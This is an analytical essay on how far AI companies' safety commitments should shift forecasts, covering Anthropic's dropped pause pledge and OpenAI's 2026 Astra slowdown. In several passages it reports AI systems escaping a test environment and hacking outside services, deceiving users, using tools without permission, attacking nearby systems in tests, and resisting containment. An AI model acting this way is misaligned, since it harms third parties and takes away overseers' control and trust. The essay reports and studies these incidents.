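Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The most demanding safeguards are now in the industry list, and Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The Roadmap goals scored in the previous chapter are part of the new version, but Anthropic does not treat them as hard commitments either.

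Anthropic gave several reasons. It said its test results were too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments that a threshold mattered. It also said that American politics had turned toward competitiveness and growth, and that federal action on AI safety had been slow. It added that one company might be unable to implement some of the later safeguards alone, and cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

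Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe". The least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

Anthropic's argument that pausing could backfire depends on a comparison that the company does not make in numbers. Suppose that a careful company's models carry a 1% risk of causing a catastrophe and two careless rivals' models carry 3% each, for a total of about 7%. If the careful company stops and the rivals' risk stays the same, the total falls to about 6%. Pausing backfires only if it adds more than one percentage point to the rivals' combined risk, perhaps because they gain customers and speed up, or because they lose safety research that they would have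 copied.

Anthropic needs a stronger argument against pausing when the pause rule would actually apply. A company has to pause only when its model is dangerous and its safeguards are not ready, so its own risk is then unlikely to be as low as 1%. If that risk were 5%, pausing would make things worse only if it raised the rivals' risk by more than five percentage points. That is possible, since a company with a strong lead in safety research might make that much difference.

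A better defense of the change is that if Anthropic's leaders believed they would not pause alone when the time came, keeping the promise on paper would have misled everyone who relied on it. *Demonstrating Restraint* warned that the gain from breaking promises grows as AI becomes more valuable, and this applies to a promise to pause. Anthropic's leaders say they could have defined the higher safety levels so loosely that compliance was easy, but decided against it. Because the company withdrew the promise openly, the outcome is at least easy to score as "redefined".

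Anthropic says the promise did some good while it lasted, by pushing staff to build safeguards in time and encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months. Companies can also copy a decision to weaken such a promise, and the AI Safety Index found that four had weakened or dropped their pause pledges by mid-2026. In November 2026 a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organizers cited the February decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

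Anthropic would prefer rules that bind every developer, but joint pauses face their own obstacles. Ha (2026) reported in *OpenAI scraps launch of latest model over security concerns* that President Trump has resisted slowing AI development, and that by late September 2026 a lawsuit had accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of breaking antitrust law by agreeing to slow down.

### When Anthropic would still delay

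Version 3.0 keeps two situations in which Anthropic promises to delay development and release as needed. Both involve a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines for now as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then delay until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead.
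- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of that kind. It would then delay until its own protections were at least as good.

Both promises require strong evidence about rivals, and Anthropic expects it will often lack the information to tell whether either promise applies. Neither applies if several companies are close together and one of them is careless, which fairly describes the race that worries most critics.

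OpenAI had made its own rules depend on what its rivals did ten months earlier. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

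The April 2025 version also lets OpenAI lower its requirements if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

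This exception is narrower than Anthropic's withdrawal because it requires a real rival and a public notice. Its weakness is that it measures OpenAI's safeguards against the rival's, so if the rival has almost none, OpenAI can meet that standard with very few.

### What OpenAI stopped in August 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that a different unreleased model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

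OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, it described a wider slowdown in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Much of the slowdown concerned reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error.

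| Work | Stopped | Restarted |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs that could execute code or use internet tools | Right after the July hack | One by one, under new controls |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | For two weeks | By August 18 |
| Largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold as of August 18 | August 28 |
| Astra work that fell short of the new security requirements | August 7 | Case by case, with many projects still on hold on August 18 |
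| Some smaller experimental runs | Before September | Still on hold on September 1 |

The two-week pause in AI training that OpenAI reported was the first time it had paused any AI development over safety, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued.

It isn't clear how much of the slowdown the Critical rule caused. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) says the two-week pause came after the Hugging Face hack, which did not involve Astra. But in August, OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the hack. Only the restrictions on Astra announced on August 7 clearly follow from the framework.

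Even those restrictions did not halt development, because Astra work that met the new requirements continued. OpenAI can reasonably argue that the rule applies only to a model that has reached the Critical level. In early August it had not ruled out that Astra was at that level, but it did not formally classify it as Critical until September 1, when it also announced that the safeguards were good enough for release. On this reading, OpenAI acted 25 days before it had to and was never required to stop completely. But this would also mean that a company never has to stop completely if it can finish its safeguards before making the formal finding. The commitment is best rated "partly delivered."

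OpenAI also missed a smaller target. In 2025 it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. It was still rewriting the framework on August 18, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The 2025 version contained no finished standard for Critical safeguards, so OpenAI had to set that standard while trying to meet it.

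### Releasing Astra with limits

The evidence that Astra was dangerous was strong. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened web browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user's account to full control of the system.

The evidence that Astra was safe to release came mostly from OpenAI's own tests. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave each model very hard or impossible tasks and the chance to attack nearby systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI also had other safeguards, but it had not published a passing score in advance, so outsiders can't tell whether Astra's improvement was enough.

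OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after its first warning. A limited set of organizations got it first, and OpenAI said paying ChatGPT users and developers would get access within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of trusted testers could use its strongest hacking abilities.

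The slowdown came with a continuing expense for OpenAI. The company estimated that its expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work being monitored. This is an installment cost, in the first chapter's terms, so it is better evidence of intent than a promise.

OpenAI had other reasons to slow down. The hack had embarrassed it, it was preparing to go public, and several senior safety staff had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left without a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign. Both may be right, but the same rule might not hold in a quieter month or for a six-month pause.

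### The model OpenAI cancelled

On September 28, 2026, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an upgrade it had planned to launch in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

The trouble with GPT-6.1 Astra was its behavior, though some headlines blamed security concerns. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Ha that the model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task got difficult. But it was worse at staying within what users had authorized and at telling them what it had done, and it did worse overall than GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that the model was more deceptive and used outside tools without asking permission (cited in Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because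 it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

Jain described a trade-off between these faults, since training a model to persist through obstacles can also teach it to get around ones that someone put there on purpose.

In one way the cancellation is better evidence than the August pause. OpenAI did not attribute it to any threshold in its framework, so it seems to have held back a nearly finished product on its own judgment. But it already had GPT-6 Astra on sale, so it gave up an improvement rather than a product line. By mid-November it had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which Epoch AI rated about level with Anthropic's best public model. Customers waited weeks for a better version. The decision also applied only to release. Jain said OpenAI wants its development to be safe inside the company too, but reserved the phrase "extremely high bar" for models it ships to users.

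### Anthropic reaches a threshold

While OpenAI was slowing down in August, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report. Anthropic concluded that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described in the report. Under version 3.0, reports like this one largely replace the earlier commitment to pause. Anthropic must explain every three to six months why the benefits of its models justify the risks, and outsiders can object, but this only helps if the reports are accurate.

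In November, METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, criticized the August report for understating how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers go faster. That reason is plausible, but readers have to take METR's word for the conclusion.

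On November 10, five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this "on what we expect from future models" and on its overall pace, not on what it had observed from current models. METR's estimate does not test the threshold directly, because the February policy compares progress with 2018–2024 and METR used a later period. Still, Anthropic declared the threshold met less than three months after issuing a report that METR thought too mild.

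Under the February policy, meeting this threshold does not require Anthropic to stop. Its plan calls for ambitious security projects, complete central records of its AI development, systematic checks on Claude's behavior and outside review of its risk reports. The central records are one of the Roadmap goals still pending from the previous chapter, with seven weeks left to meet it. The old promise put the safeguards first, so critics would have had a strong argument that Anthropic had to wait until the records were complete.

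The two remaining promises to delay don't clearly apply either. The first applies only if no competitor will soon catch up, which Anthropic would struggle to show because OpenAI's best public model is about level with its own. The second requires Anthropic to match its competitors only if it has strong evidence that all of them have contained the risk.

Two weeks after the filing, Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones and have found them hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Axios didn't say how many held each view, so the report is better evidence that the worry exists than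 of how common it is.

Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. The July hack supports Anthropic's point, since the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing.

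## How far should an AI safety commitment move a forecast?

A safety commitment calls for separate forecasts of whether the company will do what it said and whether doing it will lower the risk, and the answers can differ widely. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company and signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. By October 15 it had started giving a team from METR access like an employee's, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR published its assessment three weeks later.

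A forecast of delivery would have proved correct within two months. The effect on risk is less certain, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose this and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, so readers at least know how much they can't check. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if the evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

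Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster gives a 90% chance to the evaluators getting access and, if they do, a 30% chance to their findings changing an important decision. The chance of both is 27%. Someone who reports only the 90% has forecast whether the evaluators will get access, but not whether their findings will change an important decision.

### A proposal due on December 15

Anthropic has also promised to publish a policy proposal on embedded evaluators by December 15, 2026. It should explain how governments can support deeper access for evaluators, including who pays them, what they need to see and what protects their independence. In late November the goal was still open.

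The first chapter's method needs three inputs, and all three here are invented. Suppose that a forecaster who had not heard of the goal would give a 40% chance to such a proposal appearing by mid-December. Suppose also that Anthropic would announce the goal 80% of the time if it was going to publish on time, and 30% of the time if it wasn't. Then:

40/60 × 0.8/0.3 = 16/9, which is a probability of 16/25, or 64%.

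The result depends most on the 30%, the assumed chance that Anthropic would announce a goal it was not going to meet. If Anthropic set goals carelessly and the figure were 60%, the estimate would rise only to 47%. If it rarely announced such goals and the figure were 10%, the estimate would rise to 84%.

As a rough check, Anthropic met between 43% and 71% of its closed Roadmap goals on time, a range that includes 64%. All of those goals were announced, so a forecaster can use the record without adjusting it.

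Later facts can still change the estimate. METR has finished an assessment from inside Anthropic, and Anthropic has described how it chooses evaluators, which means much of the material for a proposal exists. If such visible progress is three times as likely when the proposal will be on time as when it won't, the estimate rises from 64% to 84%. That seems about right, and most of the remaining 16% is the chance that the proposal comes a few days or weeks late.

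The promise has a tiny effect on risk by comparison. A policy proposal lowers risk mainly if a government acts on it. Suppose the proposal raises the chance of a good law on evaluators from 12% to 15%, and such a law would cut the chance of a serious accident by a tenth. If the proposal has an 84% chance of being published, the promise cuts the chance of a serious accident by about one part in 400. These inputs are guesses too, but no plausible guess makes the effect large.

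### Four kinds of costly signal

The 30% in that example stands for announcements that lead nowhere, which are rarer when the announcer has something to lose. The four kinds of costly signal in the first chapter come from research on threats and promises between states. CSET's *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, applies them to AI.

| Kind of signal | When the company pays | Example in AI safety |
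|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it backs down | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk cost | At the start, whatever happens next | A testing facility |
| Installment cost | Later, and repeatedly | OpenAI's extra monitoring of its own AI work |
| Reducible cost | At the start, but it may earn the money back | Research into models that people can interpret |

A safety framework mostly belongs in the first row. It is easy to publish, and it constrains a company only to the extent that its audience punishes it for backing out. When Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment, the visible consequence was criticism, including unfriendly headlines in *The Wall Street Journal* and *TIME*. That hurts a company that recruits on its reputation for safety, but much less than falling behind in building better models would.

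The pause commitment also had an exception from the beginning. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes a footnote in the first policy that let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless rival. The second version widened the exception, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. Few people outside the company seem to have read the promise as conditional, but a footnote like this makes it less binding.

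Spending is usually a stronger signal, depending on how much of the money has already been spent. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up embedded evaluation. Anthropic's share is $200 million a year, or about 1% of its revenue at the early-2026 rate. That is still a forecast, whereas OpenAI is already paying for its extra monitoring. Anthropic's signal will grow stronger with each year's payment. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses and governments use AI, which gives it a reason to want the technology to look safe.

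Even a signal that requires real sacrifice can become outdated. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner counted it as an installment cost when Anthropic held back its first Claude chatbot until another company had released a similar product. Many people took the delay as a sign that Anthropic would not push AI capabilities forward. By 2026 its models were among the most capable in the world. The delay was good evidence of the company's intentions at the time, but much weaker evidence three years later, when it had new investors, rivals and products.

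### What a pause commitment is worth

A pause commitment concerns a situation that may never arise, so it needs a different calculation. Suppose a company develops a dangerous model two years after making the promise, and its safeguards are not ready. The promise makes it stop only if the rule is still in force, the company judges that its model has crossed the threshold, and the company then obeys the rule:

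P(the rule stops it) = P(rule survives) × P(company declares the threshold crossed) × P(company stops)

Each probability assumes that the previous step has happened.

Anthropic's promise lasted 29 months, from September 2023 to February 2026. If promises like this face the same risk of withdrawal every month and last 29 months on average, the chance that one survives for 24 months is e^(−24/29), or 44%. With invented values of 60% for declaring the threshold crossed and 50% for stopping:

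0.44 × 0.60 × 0.50 ≈ 0.13

A company might also stop without a rule requiring it. If the chance of that is 5%, the total chance of stopping is 13% plus 5% of the remaining 87%, or about 17%. On these numbers, the promise more than triples the chance that the company stops, but it would still continue more than four times out of five.

The lifetime of one commitment is very little evidence. If pause commitments lasted eight months on average, about one in 40 would reach 29 months, and if they lasted 95 years on average, about one in 40 would end by then. Anthropic's case is therefore compatible with any average in that range, and the chance of a commitment surviving two years could be anywhere from 5% to 98%. Using that range in the rest of the calculation gives a total between 6% and 33%.

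Evidence from other companies narrows the range a little. In December 2025 METR found conditions for halting development in eight of 12 safety frameworks. By mid-2026, four of those eight companies had weakened or dropped their pause pledges, according to the AI Safety Index. About half the pledges survived, which fits the 44%, but the four companies watch and copy each other, so they are closer to one or two independent cases than to four. A weakened rule can also still have some effect, as OpenAI's did in August 2026.

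There is even less evidence on whether companies stop. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from very few cases, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record so that a single case can't produce an estimate of 0% or 100%. OpenAI's partial slowdown over Astra is the clearest test so far. Counting it as a stop gives an estimate of (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or 67%, and counting it as a failure gives 33%. A second case with the same result would move these estimates only to 75% and 25%.

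The 13% also looks too high because the steps depend on one another. A dangerous model is likely to be valuable, so the pressure to abandon the rule is greatest just when the rule is about to apply. The rule also gives a company an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed if doing so would bring a very costly set of safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave this as one justification for its rewrite.

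In November 2026, less than nine months after dropping its pause commitment, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. That threshold uses the definition that the old policy gave to the more demanding of its two levels for AI research. The announcement came 38 months after the first policy, and a rule with an average life of 29 months has about a 27% chance of lasting 38 months.

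### How forecasting questions turned out

Prediction sites have hosted a few questions about AI safety commitments, and the results need careful reading. On Metaculus, which combines many people's forecasts, *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models* (jleibowich and will_aldred, 2023) asked whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would pause a model before 2025 after detecting dangerous capabilities. The question opened in the same month as Anthropic's first policy, and the answer was no for all three.

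None of the companies had announced a model that its own rules required it to pause, so these were not three broken promises. A "yes" required both a dangerous model and a decision to stop for it, so a "no" doesn't show which was missing.

Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024) covered pauses of all training runs above a certain size, announced by the end of 2025. Forecasters put the probability at 2.5% at one point and at 0.1% by about October 2025. OpenAI's first safety pause came seven months after the deadline, and it's debatable whether it would have counted, since the company stopped one stage of training on its latest models.

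A disagreement about Anthropic provided a more direct test. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, had argued that its commitments could well force it to pause at some point. Oliver Habryka, a critic of Anthropic, opened a prediction market on the question. By April 2026 the market price was around 0%, according to the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

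Thresholds have been easier to trigger than pauses. Another prediction market, Manifold's *Will any LLM released by EOY 2025 be dangerously ASL-3*, resolved "yes" in May 2025, the month Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections. Anthropic did so only as a precaution, so even this simple question depended on how to interpret a company's announcement.

The forecasting company FutureSearch still has an open question on whether Anthropic will activate its next tier of safeguards by May 2027. The question may be hard to resolve, because version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy no longer sets out numbered tiers.

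Together, the questions support a low starting probability for a forced pause in any given year. They provide much less evidence about what a company would do with a dangerous model and unfinished safeguards, which is the case that matters.

### An incident report required by law

California already requires large developers to report serious safety incidents within 15 days. A company can't rewrite this rule, so forecasters looking a year or two ahead can almost ignore the chance that it will be dropped. They still have to estimate how likely the company is to notice an incident and to decide that the law covers it.

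Suppose a company notices 80% of its serious incidents, classes 70% of those as reportable and files 95% of the reports on time. The chance that an incident leads to a timely report is then:

0.80 × 0.70 × 0.95 ≈ 0.53

Suppose that without the law, the company would disclose 30% of the incidents it noticed, or 24% of all incidents. These numbers are invented, but they imply a plausible weak point. A company is more likely to decide that something was not an "incident" than to miss the deadline. When a model misbehaves in an internal test, there is no victim who might go public, as there is after a break-in at another company.

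The law also changes what silence means. Say there is a 20% chance of a serious incident in some three-month period, and no report appears. With 53% reporting, the chance that an incident happened anyway is:

(0.20 × 0.47) / (0.20 × 0.47 + 0.80) ≈ 10%

With 24% reporting, the figure is 16%. Silence under the law is therefore more reassuring, though it only halves the worry. This applies only to someone who would see a report. If the state keeps reports confidential, the public learns much less from silence.

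A company can report as promised without lowering risk. A report arrives after the event, so it helps only if the company, its rivals or the state change something because of it.

### Are voluntary pledges worth anything?

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's rewrite of its policy settled how to treat voluntary promises. "From this point, there are no commitments, only statements of intent," he writes. He credits Anthropic with admitting the change before it had to act, but argues that it broke promises people had relied on when deciding whether to support the company. Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. On this view, a forecaster should ignore a company's published rules and look at who runs it and what it gains from each choice.

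Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six ways of governing AI, including American medical-device regulation, the EU's AI Act and the UK's testing institute, and rates voluntary commitments by AI companies as having the weakest institutional design. A single analyst made the ratings, and Rost concedes that the effect of weak institutions can't be separated from that of very capable technology in this sample.

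Defenders of the pledges claim that a public goal organizes work inside a company. Anthropic says that many of the goals in its Roadmap need people in different departments, with different managers, to coordinate, and that a published goal acts as a "forcing function".

The other claim is that pledges turn into law. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that adopted frameworks after Anthropic did, and write that these frameworks were a foundation for the laws in California and New York and for the EU's rules on advanced models. California law still required developers to publish a framework and comply with it after Anthropic dropped its pause commitment.

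Mowshowitz accepts much of this. He lists the ASL-3 safeguards, the frameworks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and the new state laws among the policy's achievements. Williams and Freund had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause. The two sides disagree more about which forecast matters than about what happened. The evidence favors the skeptics on whether a company will stop when stopping would hurt it badly, but a public goal probably makes a company more likely to build safeguards it can afford.

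The evidence for that help is still weak. The claim about internal coordination comes mostly from Anthropic, and nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without its promises. King and Lenox, who did have a comparison group, found no such benefit in the chemical industry. The claim about law is easier to verify, though the laws adopted the duty to have a framework but not the duty to pause.

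Abandoning a promise can even improve the information a company gives out. Now that crossing a threshold no longer triggers an automatic pause, Anthropic has less reason to deny crossing one, and in November 2026 it declared that it had. But METR's criticism of the August risk report, which Anthropic wrote after dropping the pause commitment, suggests that a company can still have other reasons to play down bad news.

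### How much to adjust

The table summarizes this as rough multipliers for the odds. The three middle rows come from the worked examples, which use invented inputs, and the other two are judgments. The multipliers apply only when the starting odds come from cases without a commitment. For the pause commitment, they apply to the odds that the company would stop if it had a dangerous model and its safeguards weren't ready.

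| Commitment | Multiply the odds by | Example | Effect on risk if kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague pledge, such as to "protect children" | 1 | 50% stays 50% | Impossible to say |
| Document or test with a date, within the company's control | 2 to 3 | 40% becomes 64% | Small |
| Pause commitment that the company can rewrite | About 4, but anywhere from 1 to 9 | 5% becomes 18% | Potentially large |
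| Incident report required by law | 3 to 4 | 24% becomes 53% | Modest, mainly through better information |
| Safeguard the company is already paying to run | 5 or more | 50% becomes 83% | Depends on the safeguard |
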